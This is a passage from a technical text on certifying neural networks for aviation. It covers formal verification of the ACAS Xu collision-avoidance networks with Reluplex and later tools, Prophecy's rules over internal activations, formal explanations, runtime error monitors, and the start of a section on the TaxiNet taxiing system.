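The Pong tree takes as input seven numbers that another program extracted from the image, including the ball's position and velocity, rather than the image itself. Bastani and colleagues consider this limitation reasonable for safety-critical systems, and point out that most proofs need a model of the world in terms of such quantities anyway. For a landing aircraft, however, the hard part is estimating those quantities from images. A proof that begins "if the runway is 3 degrees to the left" is only as reliable as the network's estimate of that angle.

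Fitting a tree directly to the pixels does not solve this. Each test in such a tree compares one pixel with a threshold, and the pixel at row 200, column 300 may change from white stripe to grey asphalt when the aircraft drifts by half a degree. To recognise a runway at every position and distance, the tree would need separate branches for each, and a path with 15 tests examines at most 15 pixels out of perhaps a million. The skin colour rule above is readable because it concerns a single colour, but that also means it cannot distinguish a face from a wooden table of the same shade.

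Inventing example images also causes problems. If TREPAN drew each pixel separately from its own distribution, the images would look like television static, and the tree would learn how the network responds to static. Bastani, Kim and Bastani sample from clusters, but the values within each cluster are still independent, so the images would be blurred averages with noise on top. An exact conversion would avoid invented images, but EC-DT already needs 24 days for 30 neurons, and its conditions would be weighted sums over a million pixels.

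Decision trees suit perception only after the image has been reduced to a manageable set of quantities. The network's later layers are one possible source of these quantities because they condense the image, and some researchers have trained trees on their activations.

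## ACAS Xu: proving rules about a collision-avoidance network

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its inputs are distances, angles and speeds that other equipment has measured, so engineers can state rules about it without mentioning pixels. This has made it a standard test case for programs that prove rules about neural networks.

The system tracks one nearby aircraft, the intruder, and periodically issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The advisory depends on seven inputs: the distance and direction to the intruder, the difference between the two headings, the speed of each aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

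### A table too large for the aircraft

To generate the advisories, engineers modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to several possible next situations with known probabilities, and computed a score for every advisory in every situation. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting lookup table takes up hundreds of gigabytes in raw form, and that the horizontal table still exceeds 2 gigabytes after engineers thinned it out by a factor of about 180. By comparison, the latest versions of one flight management computer have 512 megabytes of memory.

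Researchers therefore trained neural networks to imitate the table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a prototype with 45 networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one of five possible previous advisories and one of nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation, which leaves five inputs. Each has a total of 300 ReLU neurons across six hidden layers and outputs a score for each of five advisories. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

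Unlike the decision trees in the previous section, which imitated networks, the ACAS Xu network imitates a table. The table gives the intended advisory for each situation it lists, which is far more than the developers of a perception network usually have. It doesn't cover situations between its entries, but the network still produces an answer for them. Earlier certification work on collision avoidance included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if none of them had gone wrong, the 3/n estimate would only support a failure rate below about one in 500,000, and only for encounters like the simulated ones.

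### One rule in words and as a formula

Katz and colleagues wrote ten safety properties for the networks. One of them is that if the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network does not advise clear of conflict. As a formula, the rule is

1,500 ≤ r ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v ≥ 980, w ≥ 960 ⇒ the score for clear of conflict is not the lowest

where r is the distance in feet, θ the direction of the intruder in radians (0 is straight ahead), ψ the difference between the headings (π means opposite), and v and w the speeds of the aircraft and the intruder in feet per second.

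The formula covers far fewer situations than its description. The aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second at these speeds, so they are less than a second apart, and a strong turn would change the heading by less than 3 degrees in that time. The angle ψ runs from −π to π, so an intruder with ψ = −3.13 is also flying almost straight at the aircraft, but the formula excludes it. A certifier has to read the formula as well as the description, because the proof applies only to the formula.

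### How Reluplex searches for a counterexample

The solver in the earlier two-neuron example tried every pattern of neurons being on or off. With 300 neurons, there are about 10⁹⁰ patterns. Katz and colleagues' solver, Reluplex, avoids most of them by delaying the choice between on and off for as long as possible.

It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. Simplex starts from a guess and adjusts one quantity at a time until every inequality holds or it becomes clear that they cannot all hold. Reluplex treats each neuron as two quantities, its weighted sum and its output, and lets them disagree temporarily. Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that amounts to

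N(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

and ask whether any x between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. The search goes as follows:

1. All quantities start at 0. The output must be at least 0.5, so the solver raises it to 0.5.
2. The output is the sum of the two neurons' outputs, so the solver raises the output of the first neuron to 0.5.
3. The weighted sum of that neuron is still 0, which does not fit an output of 0.5. The solver raises the sum to 0.5.
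4. This sum equals x, so x becomes 0.5.
5. The weighted sum of the other neuron becomes −0.5, which fits its output of 0. Everything now agrees, and x = 0.5 is an answer.

The solver found this answer without splitting the problem into cases. It splits on a neuron only after repairing it five times, and then examines the "on" and "off" cases separately. It also keeps calculating the range of each weighted sum, which can settle whether a neuron is on or off without a split. In the example, x lies between 0 and 1, so −x is never positive and the second neuron must be off. In the ACAS Xu networks, once the solver had split on about 10% of the neurons, these ranges often settled all the others.

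The query for a safety rule describes a violation of that rule, so the rule holds if every case leads to a contradiction. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, began as a complete rewrite of the same procedure with its own engine for linear inequalities, according to *Marabou 2.0* (2024).

### Results for the ten properties

The table shows the total computing time for all the networks on which Reluplex reached the stated result.

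| Property, in short | Networks tested | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: score for clear of conflict stays below a limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 ran out of time | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: clear of conflict never scores worst | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: not clear of conflict | 42 | all proved | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder ahead, moving away but slower: not clear of conflict | 42 | all proved | 3.5 |
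| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | proved | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: clear of conflict | 1 | proved | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | ran out of time | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation, previously weak left: clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | violated | 11 |
| 9. Intruder nearby, previously weak right: strong left | 1 | proved | 28 |
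| 10. Distant intruder: clear of conflict | 1 | proved | 5.5 |

General-purpose solvers could not have produced these results. On eight simpler queries with a four-hour limit each, the best of the five tested solved three, while Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds each.

When a solver shows that a network violates a rule, people have to decide which one to change, and the answer differed for the two violated properties. For property 8, the counterexample exposed a fault in the network, an input on which it disagreed with the table. Simulations had already hinted at this discrepancy, and the remedy was to retrain the network. For property 2, the rule was at fault. The networks tend to repeat the previous advisory, so they may continue a turn when the intruder is already far away, and the researchers decided that this was acceptable.

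People also wrote all ten rules, so the experiment tests rule checking, not rule extraction. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) comes closer to extraction. The researchers identified regions of the input space where one advisory should apply throughout, then used Reluplex to look for exceptions. They proved that the network gives no wrong advisory in 125 regions, and they ruled out particular wrong advisories in another 52.

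Each of these rules concerns a single advisory, but a collision results from a sequence of advisories. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) reported that no one had yet proved that the 45 networks prevent a collision from every starting position. Researchers have proved such properties for simplified systems, including the notional ones in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), by calculating all the positions the aircraft could reach at each step.

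### How far the tools have come

Verification tools have become much faster since 2017. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 186 queries based on the same ten properties, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. Three tools answered all 186, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47.

The best tools now mostly use bound propagation. For each neuron, they calculate upper and lower limits on its output, expressed as weighted sums of the network's inputs. If the limits on the final scores exclude a violation, the rule holds. Otherwise the tool splits the problem and calculates tighter limits for each part. Graphics processors can do this for many parts at once.

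Larger networks remain harder to verify. On networks that sort small photographs into 100 classes, the competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 129 of 200 queries. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) builds on Reluplex to verify convolutional networks, the usual type for images. Christensen and colleagues cite a comparison of tools for air-to-air collision avoidance in which no tool could both guarantee an answer and handle large networks.

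The tools can also be wrong. One set of 50 queries in the competition contained only false rules with well-hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but NeuralSAT, which came second overall, reported proofs for 12 of the false rules, and another tool, CORA, did so for 18. The benchmark's designers say such a result probably indicates a bug in the tool. Certifiers therefore have good reason to want proofs that another program can check, which Kaulen and colleagues name as a long-term goal.

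### What complexity theory rules out

Katz and colleagues proved that finding a counterexample is NP-complete, so better tools cannot remove the worst case. This is the counterpart of Wurm's result on checking rules. Typical queries may be far easier, as ACAS Xu shows, but nobody can be sure in advance that a query will finish in the time allowed. If it doesn't, the certifier has no evidence about whether the rule holds.

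Wurm also studies sets of rules, calling a set consistent if some network could obey all of its rules, and exhaustive if it allows at most one output for every input. Deciding whether a set is consistent, or whether it is exhaustive, is co-NP-hard for rules built from intervals, weighted sums or M-of-N conditions. The difficulty depends on the rules and not on the size of any network, so if thousands of extracted rules replace a large network that is intractable to check, checking the rules may be intractable too.

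One of Wurm's theorems seems to undermine rule extraction altogether. A finite set of these rules can be both consistent and exhaustive only if the network it describes gives the same output for every input. For example, a network might output x for every x between 0 and 1. A rule can require the outputs for these inputs to lie between 0 and 1, but a second network whose graph bends slightly in the middle also obeys it. Adding rules with narrower intervals limits the size of the bend but never eliminates it.

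The theorem matters less for ACAS Xu than it seems, because it concerns exact numerical outputs and the aircraft needs only the advisory. An exact conversion such as EC-DT could in principle describe the advisories completely, but not in a practical time for a network of 300 neurons.

### Working backwards from an output

The methods described so far start with a rule and check it. Preimage methods start with an output, such as "strong left", and calculate the set of inputs that lead to it, called its preimage. Calculating the exact set is intractable for networks with many inputs, so *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) approximates it. An under-approximation contains only inputs that give the chosen output but may miss some, while an over-approximation contains all of them but may also include others.

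The network from the solver example earlier shows how this works:

N(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1), for x between 0 and 3.

Suppose an engineer wants the inputs for which N(x) ≥ 0.5. The first neuron is always on, so its output is x. The second neuron may be on or off, because x − 1 ranges from −1 to 2. The method therefore replaces its curve with the straight line 2x/3, which lies on or above it, so N(x) is at least x − 4x/3 = −x/3. This lower bound never reaches 0.5, so the under-approximation is empty.

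Splitting on the second neuron fixes this. When the neuron is off, x is at most 1 and N(x) = x, so N(x) ≥ 0.5 for every x from 0.5 to 1. When it is on, N(x) = 2 − x, so N(x) ≥ 0.5 for every x from 1 to 1.5. Together these give the rule "if 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1.5, then N(x) ≥ 0.5", which has no exceptions and covers every input whose output is at least 0.5.

Each piece of an under-approximation is a sound rule, so extraction and proof happen in one step. The method can stop at any time, and the rules it has found by then are valid. It estimates the share of the preimage they cover by random sampling, so only that figure is approximate. Rules for a larger network are harder to read than this one, because after several splits their conditions include which internal neurons are on.

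Björklund and colleagues' program, PREMAP2, runs at least ten times faster than its predecessor on control tasks. It can also handle convolutional networks. For example, it can estimate how often a traffic-sign classifier still gives the right answer when arbitrary colours fill a square patch of one photograph.

### Keeping the table where the network fails

In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour and colleagues use the network where a solver can show that it agrees with the table, and keep the original table entries everywhere else.

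In the design Christensen and colleagues describe, the values listed in the table divide the input space into boxes. For each box, a fast tool computes bounds to check whether every advisory the network could give there is consistent with the table. If it cannot decide, Reluplex and another solver attempt the check. The engineers store the table entries for every box that still lacks a proof. In flight, a small program checks whether the current situation falls in a stored box. If it does, the program uses the table entry, and otherwise it runs the network.

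The study covered the part of the problem where both speeds are fixed and no time is left until loss of vertical separation, which gave 304,000 boxes. In the two best versions, the network agreed with the table 95.4% and 95.8% of the time. The stored entries took only 162 and 39 kilobytes, but the networks needed about 122 and 218 megabytes. Both networks fit into 512 megabytes, but they are far larger than the earlier prototype, which took 3 megabytes.

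This gives a certifier unusually strong evidence. The table serves as the requirements, and the proofs and stored entries together show that the software meets them throughout the region studied, including between the table's grid points. The certifier doesn't have to understand the network or estimate how well it generalises. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* applies the draft aviation standard for machine learning to ACAS Xu, using assurance-case patterns, which are templates for arguments that link each claim to its evidence. The proofs don't show whether the table itself keeps aircraft apart. Katz and colleagues mention that networks can sometimes outperform the table because their outputs vary smoothly. The hybrid loses any such improvement that the solver flags as a disagreement.

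Christensen and colleagues built a simpler version for two open-source systems modelled on early ACAS X prototypes. They ran each network on every grid point and stored the points it got wrong. Their networks got at least 97% of the points right in the best configurations, and each network combined with its stored points is right on all of them. But this check guarantees nothing between grid points, where a real aircraft will nearly always be.

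ACAS Xu may not need the network. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compresses the tables into flowcharts of yes-or-no questions that share identical parts. The compression is exact, and checking a safety property means testing whether the set of violations is empty. For a function that already exists as a table, this seems a better starting point for certification than a network with a safety net. The method does not apply to perception, which has no table to compress.

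### Rounding errors

Proofs about networks usually treat weights and inputs as real numbers, but computers round. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A network adds thousands of numbers, and different processors may add them in different orders. If two advisories have almost equal scores, rounding can change which one the system selects.

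Rounding also affects the solver. Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower. It measures the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculates if the error exceeds one millionth, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed that the problem occurs in practice by systematically searching for and finding images on which a network violated a property that a verifier had supposedly proved.

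The 2025 competition had the same issue. Some counterexamples broke a rule on one machine but not on another, so the organisers scored the results twice, the second time accepting counterexamples that missed by up to one millionth. Under the second scoring, 19 of the 190 proofs that the tool NNV reported for the photographs with 100 classes became errors.

A certifier can ask the engineer to prove that the score for clear of conflict exceeds the lowest score by more than rounding on the aircraft's processor could account for, rather than only that it is not the lowest. This requires an upper bound on that processor's rounding error and a solver that controls its own rounding.

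### Why the method does not carry over to images

ACAS Xu rules are easy to write because the network's inputs are the quantities the rules are about. "The intruder is directly ahead" is a condition on one number, whereas "there is a runway ahead" involves perhaps a million pixels. The runway condition has to be true for every runway, distance, angle and kind of light, and false for every motorway. A formula that did this would itself be a runway detector and would make the network unnecessary. An engineer could use a second network as the condition, but the proof would then show only that the two networks agree.

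Verifiers of image networks therefore mostly prove that small changes to a given photograph leave the output the same, and Katz and colleagues tested the equivalent property on ACAS Xu. One competition benchmark limited the change in each pixel to 1/255 of the brightness range, and another benchmark allowed camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre. For traffic signs, with changes of 1 to 15 brightness steps, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 43 of 45 rules and proved none.

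Another benchmark comes closer to testing rules about what an image shows. It places an image generator in front of a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. The generator draws a picture from the aircraft's sideways position and heading, plus two numbers for variations in the surroundings. The combined network has only these four inputs, so rules about position and heading are easy to state again, and six of the seven tools answered all 60 queries. However, the proofs apply only to pictures the generator can draw, and they don't establish that a real camera's images are among them. Other researchers keep real images and split the proof at an internal layer, where they set a condition on neurons instead of pixels.

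## Prophecy: rules over a network's internal activations

Prophecy is a rule extraction tool from researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center and Carnegie Mellon University. Its rules place conditions on the neurons of one internal layer, so nobody has to describe an image pixel by pixel. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the method, and Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, present it as a finished tool. Each rule has the form

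σ(F_l(x)) ⇒ P(F(x))

where x is an input, F_l(x) the activations of layer l, F(x) the network's output and P a property of that output, such as "the output is 5". The condition σ is a list of limits on individual neurons. In the 2019 version each listed neuron had to be on or off. The current version also accepts thresholds, such as "neuron 4 is at most 1,742". Neurons that are not on the list can take any value.

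The method relies on the network having condensed the image by layer l. Two handwritten fives may share few pixels and still switch on the same neurons in a late layer, so a rule about that layer can cover many different inputs. In one of the ACAS Xu networks, a rule about layer 5 covered 109,417 of 384,221 sample inputs.

### From activations to rules

Prophecy works as follows:

1. Run the network on a set of examples and record the activations of one layer, either as numbers or as on/off.
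2. Label each example with the property of interest, such as the digit the network chose or whether its choice was correct.
3. Fit a decision tree that predicts the label from the activations.
4. Keep every path that ends in a pure leaf, meaning that all the training examples that reach it have the same label. The tests along the path become σ. The number of training examples that reach the leaf is the rule's support.
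5. Test each rule on held-out examples, measuring its precision and its recall, which is the share of examples with the predicted label that satisfy the rule.
6. Give the rule with the largest support to the solver Marabou, which tries to prove it.

An engineer can keep a few good paths from Prophecy's tree and ignore the rest, so the tree, unlike the surrogate trees described earlier, doesn't have to imitate the network on every input.

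Gopinath and colleagues illustrate the method in their 2019 paper with a small network that has two inputs. Its first layer has two neurons:

A = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

B = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

The second layer computes C = ReLU(0.5A − 0.2B) and D = ReLU(−0.5A + 0.1B), and the network outputs class 1 if C is larger than D. Five examples give the following table:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | A | B | Class 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
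| (0, −1) | on | off | yes |
| (1, −1) | on | off | yes |
| (1, 0) | on | on | yes |
| (4, 3) | on | on | no |
| (0, 1) | off | on | no |

The two examples with both neurons on have different labels, so Prophecy discards that path. The path "A on, B off" is pure and gives the rule "if A is on and B is off, the output is class 1". This rule is easy to prove by hand. If B is off, its value is 0, so C = ReLU(0.5A) and D = ReLU(−0.5A). A is on, so it is positive, which makes C positive and D zero. The rule therefore holds for every input that meets its condition, not just the two in the table.

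Purity alone does not make a rule true. The shorter rule "if B is off, the output is class 1" also fits all five examples, but it fails on the input (−1, 0), which switches both neurons off. C and D are then both 0, so class 1 does not win. None of the five examples had both neurons off, so only a proof attempt or a test that happened to include such an input would have exposed the mistake.

### Rules for handwritten digits

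Gopinath and colleagues ran the 2025 tool on a network that reads handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 784-pixel images. The network's last two layers have 32 and 10 neurons. They looked for rules that predict when the network correctly recognises a particular digit.

| | Rule for digit 5 | Rule for digit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 10 neurons | 32 neurons |
| Conditions | 12 thresholds | 15 on/off conditions |
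| Support | 4,332 images | 917 images |
| Test precision | 100% | 94.66% |
| Test recall | 78.18% | 18.44% |
| Digits excluded by proof | all nine others | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 |
| Time | 15 seconds | 20 minutes |

The solver handles each of the other nine digits separately. For the first rule, it checks whether any input satisfies the conditions while, say, 3 scores higher than 5. For digit 2, it ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3. A certifier therefore has no proof that the network never confuses these digits with a 2, though the timeouts don't show that it does.

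The rule for digit 5 is less impressive than its figures make it seem. It concerns a layer of ten neurons at the end of a network with ten possible answers, so these neurons are probably the scores for the ten digits. The rule requires neuron 5 to be above 2,202.6 and every other neuron except neuron 9 to be at most 1,778.3. If the neurons are the scores, the rule already guarantees that 5 scores much higher than eight of the other digits, so the network can't choose any of those eight. The solver then only has to rule out 9, which could still outscore 5 because its limit is 2,664. According to the 2019 paper, rules about a layer too close to the output are uninteresting. The rule for digit 2 uses an earlier layer and reveals more about how the network works, but it has low recall and an incomplete proof.

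The proofs also don't show that the network's output is correct. Prophecy learned rules for when the network correctly outputs 5, but the solver proved only that it outputs 5, because there is no formula for which digit the writer intended. The same problem arose with a network that predicts the noise of an aircraft wing section. Prophecy found rules for when the prediction error stays below 0.192, but nobody knows the true noise for every possible input. The researchers therefore replaced this property with a weaker one that a solver can check: the prediction stays within 0.192 of the range of predictions for the supporting examples.

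### What the proof covers

The solver searches for counterexamples to the rule only inside a box, so it does not check every image that satisfies σ. Prophecy sets the box's limits to the lowest and highest values that each pixel and each neuron in the layer takes across the supporting training images.

For digit 5, the proof is much stronger than a test on the 4,332 supporting images, because the box contains far more than those images. Each pixel can vary separately within its range, so the proof also covers mixtures of different fives and many patterns nobody would draw, as long as their activations stay within the limits too.

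But the box leaves out some real fives. If a pixel near the edge is black in all 4,332 images, a new five with a stroke that touches this pixel lies outside the box even if it satisfies every condition on the neurons. The 78.18% recall is therefore an upper limit on the share of correctly recognised fives that the proof covers, and the true share may be much lower. Prophecy can count how many held-out examples fall inside a proved region, and a certifier should ask for that number.

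A certifier should also check how far Prophecy shrank the box. If the first attempt fails, the tool sets the layer's activations to their values for a single example and tries again. If that fails too, it also restricts the input to that example's image. The last attempt always succeeds, because it shows only that the network gives a known output for that image.

Verifying the region defined by an activation pattern, rather than the region around a single image, can cover more images. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, found that the regions verified around individual images were too small to contain images from the test set. With activation patterns, they could verify a significant region of the input space, and the patterns still covered 84% of the MNIST data. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) looks for a pattern that a solver can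 verify with as few conditions as possible, since removing a condition can let in more images and never excludes any. It notes that current solvers cannot handle the largest networks.

### CLIP: many activations and few examples

Gopinath and colleagues also tried Prophecy on CLIP, a large OpenAI model that can classify a picture by choosing the caption that fits it best. CLIP correctly classified 98.12% of 5,173 pictures of cars and trucks. To find rules that predict whether CLIP is right, the researchers recorded 263,168 activations at layer 18 for each of 400 pictures it had classified correctly and 97 it had got wrong.

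| Rule predicts that CLIP is | Conditions | Training precision | Test precision | Test recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | 6 | 100% | 66.99% | 69.00% |
| wrong | 3 | 100% | 36.36% | 8.16% |

These test results are close to chance. Judging from the percentages, the test set had 149 pictures, of which CLIP classified 100 correctly. Predicting "right" for every picture would have a precision of 67.1%, slightly higher than that of the rule for correct classifications. CLIP had misclassified 4 of the 11 pictures (36%) flagged by the rule for errors, compared with 33% of the whole test set. These results give little support to Gopinath and colleagues' claim that the rules "show potential".

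The training precision of 100% is not evidence either, because Prophecy keeps only pure paths, which always have a training precision of 100%. With so many activations, a tree can find pure paths by coincidence. If each neuron were on or off at random, with no connection to CLIP's errors, the probability that a given neuron perfectly separates ten pictures into those CLIP got right and those it got wrong would be 2/2¹⁰, or 1 in 512. There would be about 514 such neurons among 263,168, but probably none among 32. Real activations are correlated, which reduces the number of independent chances, but the tree can also choose a threshold for each neuron, which increases it. The digit network had 32 neurons and 60,000 training images, so few paths stayed pure by coincidence.

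A second attempt treated cars and trucks separately. The rules for correctly classified cars and correctly classified trucks each had a test precision of about 59%, while each group made up about 34% of the test set. Part of this improvement over chance probably comes from telling cars from trucks, which CLIP does well anyway. All four rules contain a condition on neuron 396, with cars on one side of the threshold and trucks on the other. The two rules for errors flagged 12 test pictures and were correct on 4 of them.

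More examples of errors would help, but an accurate model produces few. At CLIP's error rate, collecting 10,000 errors would take more than 500,000 labelled pictures.

### Splitting a proof at an internal layer

To prove A ⇒ B about a network, an engineer can look for a rule σ at an internal layer and prove A ⇒ σ and σ ⇒ B instead. The first proof needs only the part of the network up to that layer. The engineer can reuse the second proof for every other property with the conclusion B.

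In 2019, Gopinath and colleagues tried this on an ACAS Xu network to prove that it advises "clear of conflict" throughout a certain range of distances, angles and speeds. The solver Reluplex took 31 minutes to prove this directly. With a rule about layer 5, the two halves of the proof took 2 and 5 minutes. For a larger region, Reluplex had not finished the direct proof after 12 hours. The rule covered only 5,276 of the 7,618 training inputs in that region, so the researchers proved the covered part in an hour and divided the rest into parallel jobs, the longest taking 2 hours and 10 minutes.

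The speed required a less readable rule. To prove σ ⇒ B for the smaller region, the researchers had to add conditions until the rule constrained 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. This is acceptable in an intermediate step of a proof, where nobody needs to understand σ.

For a camera network, the split leaves σ ⇒ B tractable, since its proof involves no pixels. Proving A ⇒ σ would require a formula for a condition A such as "the image shows a runway", and nobody has one. An engineer can only estimate from test images how often images of a runway produce the pattern σ.

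### Minimal explanations of a single decision

Prophecy can also explain a single decision by finding the parts of the input that were enough to satisfy a rule. It starts with all the input values fixed and frees them one at a time, keeping a value free only if the solver shows that the rule must still hold. The values still fixed at the end are a minimal explanation. In one ACAS Xu example, the intruder was 48,608 feet away and directly behind. The explanation contained the distance and the two angles but neither aircraft's speed. Experts on the system confirmed that this was a valid property and said they had not known it.

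For images, the explanation is a set of pixels, and the solver may have to answer a separate query for each pixel. Faster methods such as Anchors and SIS use sampling to estimate which pixels are sufficient. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) used a solver to check the results from Anchors and SIS. Anchors gave a sufficient set of pixels for 25% of digits, 17% of traffic signs and 3% of the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset. SIS did worse on all three.

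Bassan and colleagues speed up the proofs by merging neurons that behave similarly. The smaller network outputs a range guaranteed to contain the original network's output, so a set of pixels that suffices for the smaller network also suffices for the original. If the proof fails, they undo some of the merging and try again. The method cut computing time by 36% to 56%, but a traffic sign still took nearly three hours on average.

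*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026), which has co-authors from Airbus, frees many pixels at once by calculating an upper limit on the combined effect of the whole group. Separate proofs for each pixel are not enough, because two pixels that are harmless alone may change the output together. On one traffic-sign network, FAME took 7.4 seconds and left 322 pixels fixed on average, compared with 185 seconds and 338 pixels for the best earlier method, VeriX+. On another, its explanations were larger, at 333 pixels compared with 313 for VeriX+. Boumazouza and colleagues also produced what they believe are the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of image network.

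These guarantees are narrower than the word "sufficient" suggests. In the FAME experiments, the free pixels could change by only 0.01 for traffic signs and 0.05 for digits, on a scale where 1 is normally full brightness. The guarantee would not apply if someone painted over the free part of the sign. A reviewer also cannot assess a few hundred scattered pixels as a reason for the network's decision.

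Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, focus on the most dangerous misclassifications. Mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h sign is far more dangerous than mistaking it for a no-passing sign, but most methods treat all wrong answers alike. Their method, ViTaX, ranks pixels by how strongly they affect the score of the dangerous answer. It then finds the longest run of pixels from the top of this list for which a solver can prove that small, simultaneous changes never make the network choose that answer.

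On traffic signs, ViTaX took 47 seconds per image and returned 31 pixels on average, while VeriX, the predecessor of VeriX+, took 1,536 seconds and returned 765. The two pixel counts measure different things, although Wang and colleagues treat ViTaX's smaller count as an advantage. A small set is good for VeriX, which returns pixels that must stay fixed, but ViTaX returns pixels that can change safely, so a small set means that its proof tolerates changes to only a few pixels. The question ViTaX addresses is still more useful to a certifier, who has a list of hazards and wants evidence about each.

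### Monitoring a network in operation

Rules over activations can also serve as a runtime monitor. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) stored the activation patterns a network produced on its training data and raised a warning when a new input produced a pattern unlike any of them. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) draws boxes around the activations of correct and incorrect decisions. The monitor accepts an output if the activations lie only in a box for correct decisions, reports uncertainty if they lie in boxes of both kinds, and otherwise rejects it.

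Prophecy learns rules for correct and incorrect outputs at several layers. The monitor labels an output "correct" or "incorrect" by majority vote across these layers, and "uncertain" if the vote is tied. One weakness is that a decision tree assigns every input to some leaf, so a picture unlike anything in the training data can still get the label "correct". Cheng and colleagues designed their monitor to raise a warning for such pictures.

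*Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues, 2024) compared Prophecy with two other monitors, DeepInfer and SelfChecker. It scored each by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if a monitor's alarms match the network's errors perfectly and 0 if they are no better than chance. On 29 small networks for tabular data, Prophecy averaged 0.31, SelfChecker 0.33 and DeepInfer 0.41.

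Prophecy did much worse on a network that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Monitor | Errors caught | False alarms on correct outputs | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prophecy | 4.89% | 2.29% | 0.06 |
| Prophecy, balanced training data | 73.96% | 17.88% | 0.497 |
| SelfChecker | 64% | 3% | 0.68 |

Pinconschi and colleagues attribute the first result to a shortage of errors in the training data, which also affected the CLIP experiment. The network was right on nearly all of its training images, so the trees had few examples of failure to learn from. Balancing the numbers of correct and incorrect examples helped a great deal but produced 1,423 false alarms on 10,000 images, which would be more than one every second at ten images a second. Two of the four researchers also developed Prophecy, so they had no obvious reason to understate its performance.

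### Reviewing a rule about neuron 27

The rule for digit 2 includes a condition on neuron 27. A program can check this condition on any image, engineers can measure the rule's precision, and a solver can try to prove the rule. But a certifier also has to decide whether the software ought to behave as the rule describes. That is possible for a requirement that an aircraft sound a warning when it is low and its landing gear is up, because the reason is obvious, but nobody can judge whether an image ought to count as a 2 because neuron 27 is on.

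The rule also depends on one particular set of weights. If engineers retrain the network, neuron 27 may respond to something else, and they have to extract and prove the rules again. The landing-gear requirement, in contrast, is written before the code and remains valid if they rewrite the code. Because Prophecy finds its rule by observing the trained network, the rule cannot serve as the independent standard that certifiers compare software with.

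Reviewers can partly check a rule by looking at images that satisfy it. In 2019, Gopinath and colleagues generated new images from the regions their rules describe. The images for rules about a late layer showed the same digit written in different ways. A reviewer looking at such images could notice, for example, that a rule for 2 also admits some 7s. But this is a form of testing, so it provides no information about images the reviewer doesn't see.

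Engineers can use an obscure rule in a split proof or a monitor without knowing what neuron 27 means. In a split proof, the certifier reads A and B, which are about aircraft, and a program checks the steps in between. In a monitor, the certifier can rely on measured rates of missed errors and false alarms. But if the rule has to stand in for a missing requirement, someone has to find out what neuron 27 responds to and give it a name that a reviewer can understand.

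## TaxiNet: from a runway camera to a safety probability

TaxiNet is a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. It receives colour images of 360 by 200 pixels from a camera on the aircraft and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line, in metres, and the angle between its heading and the line, in degrees. A controller turns these estimates into a steering command, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next image.

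The system has two safety requirements. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line, because beyond that it is off the taxiway. It must also never turn more than 35 degrees away from the line, because it would then be hard to steer back.

As with the runway detector, engineers cannot rewrite these requirements as conditions on pixels. The requirements also concern the aircraft's path across many images. A single wrong estimate usually does no harm, because the controller can correct the course after the next image, but the same error may be dangerous if the aircraft is already near the edge. Whether the network is good enough therefore depends on the controller and on how the aircraft moves.

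### Replacing the network with an error table

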